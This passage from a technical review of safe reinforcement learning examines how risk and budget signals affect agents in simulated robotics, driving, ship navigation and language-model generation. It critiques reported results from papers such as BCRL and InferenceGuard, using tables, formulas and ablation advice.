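| Driving: success rate | 0.09 ± 0.10; 0.47 ± 0.34 | 0.08 ± 0.17; 0.12 ± 0.29 | 0.22 ± 0.24; 0.53 ± 0.18 |
| Driving: cost in training | 2,715 ± 366; 1,997 ± 151 | 2,471 ± 1,326; 2,001 ± 1,014 | 2,966 ± 732; 2,889 ± 549 |
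| Goal: return | 6.25 ± 3.28; 11.63 ± 2.28 | 2.96 ± 2.61; 7.31 ± 2.85 | 7.49 ± 1.56; 10.49 ± 4.64 |
| Goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 ± 0.12; 1.49 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.02; 1.07 ± 0.02 | 1.58 ± 0.13; 1.51 ± 0.02 |
| Buttons: return | 0.91 ± 0.70; 2.21 ± 1.16 | 0.15 ± 0.73; 1.38 ± 1.19 | 1.47 ± 0.68; 3.12 ± 0.99 |
| Buttons: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 ± 0.06; 1.53 ± 0.05 | 1.13 ± 0.06; 1.08 ± 0.02 | 1.58 ± 0.05; 1.53 ± 0.02 |

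With the signal, CPO's return in the hand task rose from 4,154 (± 1,798) to 7,176 (± 1,392), and its failures fell by 28%, from 6,667 (± 363) to 4,797 (± 931). All 24 averages in the table improved, but some of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, TRPO-PID's return in the hand task rose by 1,154, while the spread without the signal was 2,641. CRPO's cost in the driving task fell by less than 3%.

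The consistency of the improvements is better evidence than any single result. However, Mani and colleagues tuned the model's batch size, learning rate and update interval but mostly used published settings for the underlying algorithms, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

The signal also didn't make training safe. The Safety Gym tasks had a limit of 10 per 1,000-step episode, or 1 per 100 steps. Every agent in the table exceeded this limit on average over training, and CPO and CRPO exceeded it by about 50% even with the signal.

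The limit in the hand task was 0.1 failures per episode because agents with a limit of zero learned nothing about the task. Plain CPO with a limit of 0.01 learned to keep the hand still. Mani and colleagues also compared agents at several levels of strictness on the hand task and on a simulated walking robot called Ant. Among agents with a similar number of failures in training, those with the signal ended with higher returns than those without it.

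The gains were less consistent on three running tasks, including Ant. On Ant, CRPO with the signal ran about as well as it did without it but fell less often in training. CPO ran better with the signal but fell nearly as often.

### Off-policy algorithms and harder sensors

Mani and colleagues also ran two off-policy algorithms on the Safety Gym tasks for 2 million steps. Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) estimates each action's chance of failure and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) searches for a good action distribution within the cost limit and then fits the policy to it.

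Without the signal, CSC kept to the limit better than CVPO but did worse at the task and learned more slowly. Adding the signal made both learn faster. These results cover only Safety Gym, because the researchers could not get CVPO to train stably on the hand task or Ant.

They then repeated the goal task using CPO with three kinds of sensor. LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, produces far fewer numbers than a depth or colour camera. The results without the signal come first:

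| Sensor | Return | Cost per 100 steps | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 6.45 ± 2.91; 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12; 1.49 ± 0.03 | 7% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 ± 2.41; 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48; 1.66 ± 0.10 | 13% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 ± 1.84; 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33; 1.70 ± 0.37 | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the raw cost rates. The paper instead reports reductions of about 20%, 27% and 30%. Subtracting 1 from every rate before calculating the reductions gives those figures, so they appear to measure the reduction in cost above the limit.

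In Mani and colleagues' experiments, adding the signal raises return by between 5.2 and 5.7 for every sensor. They conclude that the signal becomes more important as observations become more complex. The percentage gain does grow, from about 80% with LiDAR to 220% with the colour camera, but this is because plain CPO earns less return with cameras. The reduction in cost grows from 0.12 to 0.30, though with the colour camera the spread between runs is larger than the reduction.

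### Moving the model to another task

A model that predicts danger might be useful in more than one task. To test this, Mani and colleagues trained a steps-to-cost model on the button task and moved it to the goal task. They first gave both tasks the same observation format, because the original sensors treat each type of object separately.

The researchers began with an untrained policy. With the transferred model frozen, CPO learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. Its final performance, however, was lower than with a model trained on the goal task from the start, because the two tasks have different hazards and a frozen model is partly wrong on the new task. When the researchers kept training the transferred model, final performance matched the model trained from the start, and the agent met the limit sooner.

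Transferring the policy along with the model gave similar results. Including the frozen model made learning substantially faster than transferring the policy alone, and continuing to train the model improved both speed and safety. A designer could therefore start with a model from a related task and update it as the agent meets new hazards.

The frozen model also helped when the goal task had a different cost limit from the button task. It predicts the number of steps to an unsafe state, which doesn't depend on how many unsafe states the designer allows.

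### A single risk number or a distribution

The model's binned output shows when an accident is likely, which a single accident probability would not. For example, two states may each have a 30% chance of an accident within 40 steps, but the accident would come within four steps in one and after about 30 in the other. A single probability would be 0.3 for both. The model would put the 0.3 in an early bin for the first state and a late bin for the second, indicating whether the agent still had time to react.

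Mani and colleagues tested three versions of the signal with CPO. A scalar estimate of how likely the current policy was to reach an unsafe state brought no improvement. A distribution over the number of steps to danger, trained only on episodes from the current policy, helped. The full method, which trains the distribution on episodes from many past policies, helped most.

They attribute the scalar's failure to CPO already having a cost critic, a network that estimates the current policy's future cost. This is plausible but incomplete. CPO uses its critic to calculate updates, but the policy doesn't receive the critic's output, so a scalar input could still have made the policy easier to learn, as the distance did on the island.

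They give two reasons for using data from past policies. Earlier policies visited more of the state space, so their data covers more kinds of danger. The model's output also changes less each time the current policy is updated.

The comparison doesn't settle whether the distribution or the data matters more, because the researchers didn't test a scalar trained on episodes from many policies, which might also have helped. More detailed risk inputs aren't always better. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026), which studies vehicle path prediction, tested a version that received the risk at every future time without learning which times mattered. On one set of motorway recordings, this version improved predictions for vehicles that weren't heading for a collision but did poorly for those within five seconds of one.

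### Tests on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested the method with five algorithms on traffic scenes from two collections of real driving, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. A simulator replayed the scenes with other vehicles that reacted to the learning car. Each agent trained on 5,000 scenes for 3.84 million steps, with four random seeds, and then drove in 1,000 new scenes. The horizon was 60 steps and each bin covered two. Results without the signal again come first:

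| Algorithm | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | NuPlan: success | NuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88%, 82% | 2.00, 1.52 | 79%, 78% | 3.26, 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81%, 90% | 2.03, 1.54 | 72%, 66% | 1.57, 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67%, 92% | 1.15, 1.22 | 52%, 71% | 2.49, 5.17 |
| CRPO | 82%, 83% | 2.61, 1.60 | 92%, 74% | 1.56, 3.52 |
| P3O | 89%, 93% | 1.96, 1.25 | 78%, 85% | 3.24, 2.75 |

Success and cost both improved in four of the ten comparisons. One improved and the other got worse in five. Both got worse for CRPO on NuPlan, where cost more than doubled. P3O was the only algorithm that improved on both measures in both collections.

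CPO improved greatly with the signal in the earlier tests, but on these two datasets it succeeded less often with it, though only by one percentage point on NuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the signal and CPO's restricted updates together make the agent too cautious in complex traffic. CPO also had far more room to improve in the driving task of Mani and colleagues, where it succeeded only 9% of the time without the signal, compared with 88% in the Waymo scenes.

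The paper reports many of these differences as statistically significant. But the tests compare two agents across 1,000 scenes, so they don't account for how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained both agents, and four seeds are too few to determine that.

When the researchers moved agents from one dataset to the other without further training, the results were again mixed. The signal raised the success rate in five of ten comparisons and lowered the cost in six.

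The signal helped most clearly when the researchers added random noise to the LiDAR readings. Plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at low noise levels, while the cost of CPO with the signal stayed below 3 at every level tested. The researchers found that the signal made the agent's actions vary less under noise, and they suggest it acts as a stabilizer. They tested only Gaussian noise, which is simpler than the effects of rain or fog.

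### Keeping the signal stable

The steps-to-cost model keeps learning while the policy uses it, so its output for the same state changes. Mani and colleagues handled this differently for on-policy and off-policy algorithms. On-policy algorithms keep the policy fixed while they collect episodes, and the researchers could update the model more often than the policy. Off-policy algorithms update the policy almost continuously, and frequent changes to the model made their training unstable, so the researchers raised the interval between model updates from 100 to 20,000.

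Keswani and Bhattacharyya keep two copies of the model. One learns from new episodes, while the other provides the signal to the policy. From time to time, the algorithm replaces the second copy with the newer version. The signal is stable between replacements, although each replacement can still make it jump.

#### Old signals in stored experience

If the interval of 20,000 is in environment steps, a run of 2 million steps uses about 100 versions of the model. An off-policy buffer that stored the model's outputs could mix signals from many of these versions. Recomputing the signals for each training batch avoids this and adds little computation, because the model has only two hidden layers of 64 units in most of Mani and colleagues' experiments.

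Recomputing the danger signal can be a mistake in PPO. PPO's update divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability when the agent took it. For example, the policy might have given braking a probability of 0.5 when the signal showed high risk. If the algorithm then recomputes the signal as low risk, the same policy might give braking a probability of only 0.2. The ratio would change from 1 to 0.4 although the policy hasn't changed. The algorithm should therefore keep the signals from the collected episodes until it has finished that update.

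#### Changes in the agent's behaviour

Recomputing doesn't help when the correct output changes with the agent's behaviour. Early in training, the warehouse robot might enter the wet patch on 60% of its visits to a neighbouring cell, and later on only 5%. A model trained on all past episodes would overstate the current danger, but one trained only on recent episodes would have few accidents to learn from and might stop warning about the cell.

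Mani and colleagues compromise by keeping a limited number of past episodes. The best size for this buffer is hard to know in advance because it depends on how quickly the policy changes and how rare accidents are.

*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) gives a reason besides drift to freeze the model. The robot's training loss includes the predicted risk of its planned path. If training could change the collision model, it could lower the loss by making the model predict less risk instead of finding a safer path. The researchers therefore train the collision model first and freeze it while the policy learns.

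### Predicted risk in flight and crowds

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, give a drone a predicted risk for each of 34 horizontal directions. The predictor works from the last 15 depth images. In training, the simulator provides the obstacles' true positions and speeds, from which the researchers calculate the target risk. For an obstacle that will come closest in time t, at distance d, the risk is

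$$e^{-\alpha t}\left(1-\frac{d}{r_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } d < r_{\text{safe}},$$

and zero otherwise. Here r_safe is the required clearance and α sets how quickly the risk falls with time. An obstacle that will pass at half the required clearance therefore has a quarter of the risk of one that will hit the drone at the same moment.

These targets depend on where the obstacles are and how they move relative to the drone, so the target for a given situation stays the same as the policy improves, unlike a steps-to-cost label. Mei and colleagues also prevent the policy's training from changing the risk predictor through this input, so the predictor's outputs keep their intended meaning.

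In simulated flights among 25 fixed and 25 moving obstacles, the drone succeeded 55% of the time with the risk predictor and 40% without it. Among 35 moving obstacles, the rates were 50% and 30%. With 20 flights per setting, these gaps amount to three and four flights and could easily be due to chance. The version without the predictor also lacked both the risk input and the extra training that taught the image network to predict risk. That training could help even if the policy never received the prediction. *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relies on this kind of training to build safety information into the network's learned features.

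#### Uncertainty about pedestrians

A robot in a crowd also needs to know how far it can trust its predictions. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predict where each pedestrian will go and give the robot an estimate of the prediction error. The estimate rises when the actual error exceeds it and falls slightly otherwise. If it is meant to cover 90% of errors, each rise is nine times as large as each fall.

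This signal also changes during use, but its meaning stays roughly the same. When pedestrians begin to move less predictably, the estimate grows until it again covers about 90% of the errors. The signal gives the robot information about recent prediction errors, which it can't get from the pedestrians' current positions.

Yao and colleagues tested the input separately from the objective. These are their results in familiar crowds:

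| Version | Success | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 92.7% | 7.3% | 12.9 |
| Predictions and uncertainty | 94.1% | 5.9% | 13.4 |
| Predictions, uncertainty and a cost limit | 96.9% | 2.9% | 17.5 |

The uncertainty input alone raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points, about as much as the variation between runs. Adding the limit on safety cost raised it another 2.8 points and halved collisions, though the robot took about 30% longer to reach its goal. The safety cost also depended on the uncertainty, because the robot incurred it by entering areas where pedestrians might go.

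Li, Guo and Li (2026) developed this approach further in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, mainly by changing the cost. They surround each pedestrian's predicted position with an ellipse, which can stretch along the direction of the largest prediction errors, whereas a circle would have to be equally wide in every direction. They also raise the safety penalty when the cost in the worst 5% of episodes is too high. In crowds that moved differently from those in training, their success rates were 5.7 to 7.4 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. The objective changed as well, so the comparison doesn't show that a better input produced the gain.

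### Predicting accidents to restrict actions

Much of the 2026 work on learned risk uses the predicted risk to control which actions the agent may take. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) learns to predict the risk of each action and then filters actions much like the pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer. *SEVI* (2026) also estimates how uncertain its risk prediction is. To be cautious, it trains two networks and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates.

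*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a small language model to predict collisions on a simulated motorway. Half of the model's 40,000 training examples came from the three frames before a collision. If the predicted risk of a chosen action is too high, fixed rules replace the action, for example with braking. *DUGM-R* switches to a separate recovery policy instead. It trains its risk estimator on 50,000 episodes collected after the main policy has stopped learning. This avoids drift during policy training, but the estimates apply only to the main policy.

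If a risk input is often wrong, the policy can learn to give it little weight, but a filter with the same errors will keep blocking safe actions and allowing dangerous ones. A filter also needs a risk estimate for each action. A steps-to-cost model gives only one distribution for the current state, so the filter can't use it to tell which action would be safer.

A filter can also interfere with learning if it often replaces the policy's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore trains the policy to choose actions close to the filtered ones, so the filter intervenes less often.

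A risk estimate has to predict harm, whether it is used as an input, a penalty or a filter. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tested a penalty on uncertainty about what would happen next, measured by how much several predictions disagreed. The agent collided more often as the penalty increased. An unfamiliar corridor can be hard to predict even when it is empty, and a familiar wall directly ahead is easy to predict but still dangerous. The paper's alternatives included time to collision and a small network trained on about 50,000 examples to predict whether the next step would end in a collision.

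## Using a budget signal with fixed datasets and language models

Nearly all the agents described so far learned by acting, and they had accidents while learning. Offline reinforcement learning avoids new accidents by training only on recorded episodes, such as the past voyages of ships through a busy strait. The agent can't test actions itself, so it has to learn from the records how much budget each action is likely to use. A language model can also work with a budget if another model scores the harm in its text.

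### Requesting a total cost from a sequence model

A Decision Transformer is a network of the kind used in language models. It learns to predict the next action in a recorded episode from the recent states and actions and the total reward over the rest of the episode. In use, the designer requests a high reward, and the network picks actions that were followed by high rewards in the data.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added the cost of the rest of the episode as another input:

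$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} c_j.$$

During training, G is the total cost incurred in the rest of the recorded episode. In use, G starts at the designer's budget and falls by the latest cost at each step, as the safety state does without discounting. The two meanings agree only if the agent goes on to spend exactly the remaining budget.

The training objective rewards the network for giving recorded actions a high probability, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. It contains no penalty for exceeding the budget, so the agent stays within a budget only by imitating episodes that did.

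This causes trouble when the designer requests more reward than the budget allows. Suppose the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 80 at a cost of 8, and the designer requests a reward of 100 at a cost of 10. The network could exceed the cost limit or earn less reward than requested. To resolve this conflict, Liu and colleagues add a copy of the best safe episode to the training data, with all its reward inputs raised by 20 and all its cost inputs raised by 2. The network then learns to produce the best recorded safe behaviour when the request is impossible.

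They tested the method on five tasks in which simulated robots run or circle, using three random seeds and 20 episodes per seed. These are the averages, with cost as a multiple of the budget:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Without relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Without randomness in the actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Decision Transformer with only the cost input added | 86.4 | 4.42 |
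| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

Adding the cost input alone didn't produce safe behaviour, as the agent exceeded the budget on all five tasks. One task, in which a car drives fast between two boundaries, accounts for more than half of the two largest averages.

Liu and colleagues also ran the trained networks with a range of budgets. The actual cost rose with the budget but stayed below it, even when the budget exceeded the highest cost in the data. However, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots budget against actual cost for trained networks of this type and finds that the two don't reliably match. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the training objective, which encourages the network to match both the requested reward and the budget. A designer wants as much reward as possible but doesn't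 need the agent to use up its budget.

### Checking whether the budget is enough

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, treat the budget as a cap. Their method, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability reinforcement learning), first estimates the least future cost that each action makes possible. Let Q*_C(s,a) be the expected discounted cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as cautiously as it can, and let V*_C(s) be the lowest such value in state s. With a current budget δ, the agent may take an action only if

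$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta.$$

This resembles the minimum safe budget of Castellano and colleagues, except that it averages over outcomes instead of taking the worst one. In their example of a dock with two passages, the right passage always crosses one wet patch, so its Q*_C without discounting is 1. In the left passage, a blocked aisle forces the robot across two patches 10% of the time, so its Q*_C is 0.2. A budget of 0.5 therefore permits only the left passage.

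#### Updating the budget after a random outcome

The obvious update is the one from Sauté RL, δ′ = (δ − c)/γ. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that when the environment and the policy are deterministic, the permitted actions under this update are exactly those that keep the total cost within the limit.

Random outcomes break this result. If the robot goes left and finds the aisle blocked, it still has a budget of 0.5, but the only way out costs 2, so it has no permitted action. For random environments, Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update:

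$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the slack, the part of the budget that the action didn't need. The robot's slack is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which it carries forward. Its new budget is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 in a clear aisle and 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 in a blocked one. The average new budget is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.5, the same as the old budget.

With this update, the agent always has a permitted action, and its expected total cost stays within the original limit. However, the theorem covers only this average, and one trip in ten has a cost of at least 2, four times the limit.

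The update raises the budget after bad luck and lowers it after good luck, which can waste reward. At the warehouse junction, the limit is 10, the two aisles cost 2 and 8, and the exits cost 6 and 1. With each aisle treated as a possible starting state, the least possible total is 3 for the aisle that costs 2 and 9 for the other, an average of 6. The method starts each episode with the least possible cost for that state plus the average slack of 4, so the budgets start at 7 and 13. Both have fallen to 5 when the robot reaches the junction, so the short exit, which costs 6, is never permitted. The robot earns 5, although the average limit allows 9. With the simpler update, the budget at the junction would be 8 or 2, and the robot would earn 7.5.

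Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can be stricter than the constraint. In a grid world where they could calculate the best policy exactly, the loss of reward was small and disappeared as the agent's movements became more predictable.

#### Excluding actions through the training data

Brahmanage and Kumar estimate the costs with Implicit Q-Learning, an offline algorithm that evaluates only actions recorded in the dataset. This stage ignores the reward.

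The next stage gives every recorded transition a random budget between Q*_C(s,a) and a fixed maximum, calculates the next budget, and trains a policy to maximize reward. An action that needs 6 units may appear with a budget of 6, 9 or 15, but never with 4. The policy mostly imitates the better recorded actions at each budget, so it learns to avoid actions the budget doesn't cover. The network could still choose such an action at run time because nothing blocks it, but Brahmanage and Kumar found they needed no extra penalty.

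For the benchmark tasks, they also replaced the budget update at run time. If the original budget is d, the cost so far is C_t and the episode lasts H steps, the policy receives

$$\delta_t = \frac{d - C_t}{H-t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This rule spreads the unspent budget evenly over the remaining steps and then discounts it. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 20 for 1,000 steps gives an input of 2.0. If 10 units remain with 100 steps to go, the input is 6.3. The rule is reasonable for episodes of fixed length, but the theorem doesn't cover it. If the agent overspends, the input becomes negative, and training is meant to exclude negative values.

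### Budgets that are rare in the data

Suppose a dataset contains 990 trips with a cost of 3 and ten with a cost of 0, and the designer wants a budget of 1. The sequence model has no complete trip with a cost of 1 to imitate, so it has to rely on relabelled copies of a zero-cost trip and on whatever the network can infer from trips with other costs.

Liu and colleagues reduced this problem before training by dividing the range of costs and rewards into a grid, keeping a fixed number of episodes from each cell and discarding the rest. Their good results with unfamiliar budgets therefore come from data with unusually even coverage.

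BCRL assigns the budgets itself, so a budget of 1 occurs often in training even if no recorded trip had a total cost of 1. A move from a trip with a total cost of 3 can also serve as an example for this budget, provided the robot could have continued more cautiously afterwards. Low-cost behaviour can still be rare in the dataset. If only ten trips show how to avoid the wet patch, the cost estimates around it depend on those ten, and an error in the estimates changes which actions count as permitted.

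Luck affects the sequence model more directly. In the dock example, a network trained to imitate zero-cost trips would go left, although one trip in ten through that passage has a cost of 2. Liu and colleagues recognize that lucky episodes can mislead their method, so they filter out rare outliers, but the zero-cost trips are too common to be filtered out because they make up 90% of trips through the passage. BCRL's estimate of 0.2 accounts for the bad outcomes if they appear in the data.

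### Results on recorded data

Brahmanage and Kumar used 38 simulated tasks from DSRL, a standard collection of datasets for offline safe learning. They ran three seeds at each of three budgets, with 20 episodes per evaluation. One competitor, CAPS, trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget. In these group averages, a cost of 1 means that the agent used exactly its budget:

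| Method | Safety Gym, 21 tasks: reward, cost | Bullet, 8 tasks: reward, cost | Driving, 9 tasks: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| BCRL | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer earned more reward than BCRL in the first two groups of tasks, and its average cost there was only 4% to 6% over the limit. On one task, however, its cost was 2.5 times the limit.

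Imitating safe episodes worked nearly as well as BCRL in the first two groups, though it needed separate training for each budget and broke the limit on several tasks. BCRL did much better than imitation on the driving tasks. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget input.

On one button-pressing task, however, BCRL's mean cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit.

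The method is sensitive to its settings because the safety of the permitted actions depends on the cost estimates. One setting controls how strongly the estimate leans towards the lowest-cost recorded actions, and changing it from 0.2 to 0.3 on a ball-running task raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested stopping the cost estimator's training early and describe the effect as minor. That is true for some tasks, but on two tasks with a circling car, giving the estimator only 20% of its training raised the cost from about 0.5 to 2.8 on one and 2.5 on the other.

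#### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent earned a reward for reaching its destination and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it came within 555 metres of another vessel. They tested it in the most congested 20% of scenarios, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed:

| Controller | Time within 555 m of another ship | Reached destination |
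|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

LSPC and CCAC, two other offline methods that accept different budgets, kept farther from other ships but usually failed to arrive. BCRL had slightly fewer close encounters than the captains but missed its destination in 12% of episodes. The other ships replayed their recorded paths and didn't react to the agent, so the test can't show how real captains would respond to it.

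### Tracking a budget while generating text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A reward model scores the finished response for helpfulness, and a cost model scores the harm as the text grows.

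The safety state z starts at a budget of 10 and follows the update from Sauté RL. Once z reaches zero, a large penalty replaces the helpfulness score. In principle, z adds no information, because the state already contains the whole text and the cost is a function of that text, but it saves the search from recomputing the accumulated cost.

#### Searching for a response within budget

Ji and colleagues' method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among its possible responses:

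1. The language model generates 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The algorithm updates z for each candidate and gives a large penalty to those with no budget left. It ranks the others by helpfulness.
3. If no candidate is safe, it tries again and prevents the model from repeating the same tokens in the same positions.
4. It keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to a total of 128 tokens.

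Suppose the budget starts at 10 and three blocks of a response have costs of 3, 4 and 5. The budget falls to 7, then 3, then −2, so the search drops the response at the third block. An alternative third block with a cost of 1 would leave a budget of 2, and the response would remain a candidate.

Another version adds a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes z and the language model's internal activations as input. It predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses to each training prompt.

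The budget is useful here because the search can compare alternatives before committing to one. Ji and colleagues also tried adding z to two methods that choose one token at a time and found no benefit. z doesn't affect those methods' choices until the budget runs out, and by then they can't change the tokens they've already chosen.

#### Measured safety and helpfulness

They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Alpaca had no safety training and Beaver had. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many harmful requests. All the searches below used 128 candidates, and the multiplier version subtracts a fixed price for harm from the helpfulness score:

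| Method | Alpaca: reward, responses within budget | Beaver: reward, responses within budget |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 6.15, 29.5% | 5.83, 75.9% |
| Beam search with multiplier | 6.58, 50.2% | 8.63, 87.4% |
| Beam search with safety state | 8.29, 58.9% | 10.31, 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08, 88.1% | 10.26, 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81, 91.0% | 10.27, 100% |

Replacing the multiplier with the safety state increased the share of responses within budget by about 9 to 10 percentage points and raised the reward. The multiplier was fixed at 5 in these runs, so a better value might narrow the gap. On Alpaca, the larger increase from 58.9% to 88.1% probably came from the retry step, which ordinary beam search lacks.

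Limiting the average cost of responses is different from limiting the cost of each one. When Ji and colleagues generated 500 complete responses from Alpaca and picked one, the multiplier gave an average cost of −1.27 but kept only 52% of responses within budget. The safety state kept 66% within budget, despite a higher average cost of 0.42.

Searching with the critic increased the time per response from 1.1 to 71 seconds for Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 seconds for Beaver.

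#### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem behind "almost surely safe" adapts the Sauté RL result for an infinite penalty. It applies to an ideal policy, but the algorithm samples only a limited number of responses. If none of them is safe after the last retry, the algorithm continues with an unsafe one, which explains how 9% of Alpaca's responses could exceed the budget.

Even a perfect search would guarantee safety only as the cost model measures it. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to calculate the safety rates. A search through many candidates can favour harmful responses that the cost model mistakenly scores as harmless, and the reported rates would count those responses as safe. The 100% safety rate for Beaver therefore means that the cost model scored every tested response as within the budget. Testing whether those responses were actually harmless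 would require an independent judge.

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the reported average costs are below zero. If the cost model can assign negative costs, harmless text can restore part of the budget and make room for harmful text later. A response could also exceed its budget midway and still finish within it, so a limit on the final total no longer implies safety at every step.

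Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

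## Testing whether the signal helped

A new method that adds a safety signal usually also has a different reward, a larger network and its own tuning. Any of these could explain why it did better than an older method. To find out what the signal contributed, a designer has to compare agents that differ only in the signal.

### Changing only the input

Removing the signal from the agent's state is a reasonable first test, but it also makes the network smaller. A designer can keep the network the same size by keeping the input and replacing its values with uninformative ones. If the reward depends on the signal, the reward must still be computed from the real values. Otherwise, the comparison changes both the agent's input and its reward.

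| Input throughout training | Information left in it | Meaning if the agent does as well as with the real signal |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | None | The signal's values didn't help |
| The value at the same step of another episode | How the signal usually changes over time | The agent needed at most a clock |
| The real value plus noise | Less as the noise grows | A rough value is enough |

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed three crossings in a shift of ten parcels. Budget values borrowed from another shift still tend to fall as the shift goes on, so the robot can use them to tell roughly how far into the shift it is, but not how many crossings it has made. If the robot does better with borrowed values than with a constant, and better still with real ones, it benefits from both the timing information and the crossing count.

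Borrowed values can also work well because the test episodes are too alike, as they were in Sootla and colleagues' single-pendulum experiment, so the test needs varied starting positions.

Spoiling the signal from the start of training measures how much it helps. If a designer spoils it only after training, the test instead measures how much the finished policy relies on it. For example, a robot that receives both its position and its distance to a fixed wet patch might come to depend entirely on the distance and fail without it, even if it could have learned just as well from position alone.

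All versions of the agent need the same amount of training and tuning, and each needs to be trained with several random seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on *CRAX*, a set of fast simulated tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean. It shrank to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to score similarly.

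Extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs. In one table, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report an agent's mean cost as 11.0 ± 0.3, an interval that appears to treat 5,000 test episodes as independent. Those episodes came from five training runs, and the interval computed across the runs is ± 1.9.

### Separating the input from the objective

When a method changes both the input and the reward, the designer needs to compare four agents: one with neither change, one with only the new input, one with only the new reward, and one with both. If the new reward works equally well without the new input, the new input is unnecessary. If the changes work together but neither works alone, the method needs both, as Sauté RL did on the double pendulum.

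Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested three of these four combinations for their own method, which limits the expected excess over the budget instead of the average cost. A simulated car had to reach a series of goals with a budget of 25:

| Version | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, no budget input | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Average limit, budget input | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
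| Excess limit, budget input | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Excess limit, budget input, varied budgets in training | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Adding the budget input under an average limit changed little. This agrees with the theory, because a policy without the input can do equally well under such a limit. Overruns became rare only when the objective changed. The table doesn't include an agent with the new objective but no budget input, so it can't show how much the input contributed to that result.

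The input helped more on one of the circling tasks. Under an average limit, it lowered the mean cost from 54.9 to 26.5 and the share of episodes over budget from 54% to 27%, while the return fell only from 52.2 to 51.3. The input probably made learning easier on this task.

### Which violations to count

A policy can be safe at the end of training and still have done a great deal of harm on the way. Tomilin and colleagues measure this harm by how far the average cost per episode, Ĉ(t), exceeds the limit d during training:

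$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by half the budget on average over all of training. Periods below the limit count as zero, so they can't offset periods above it.

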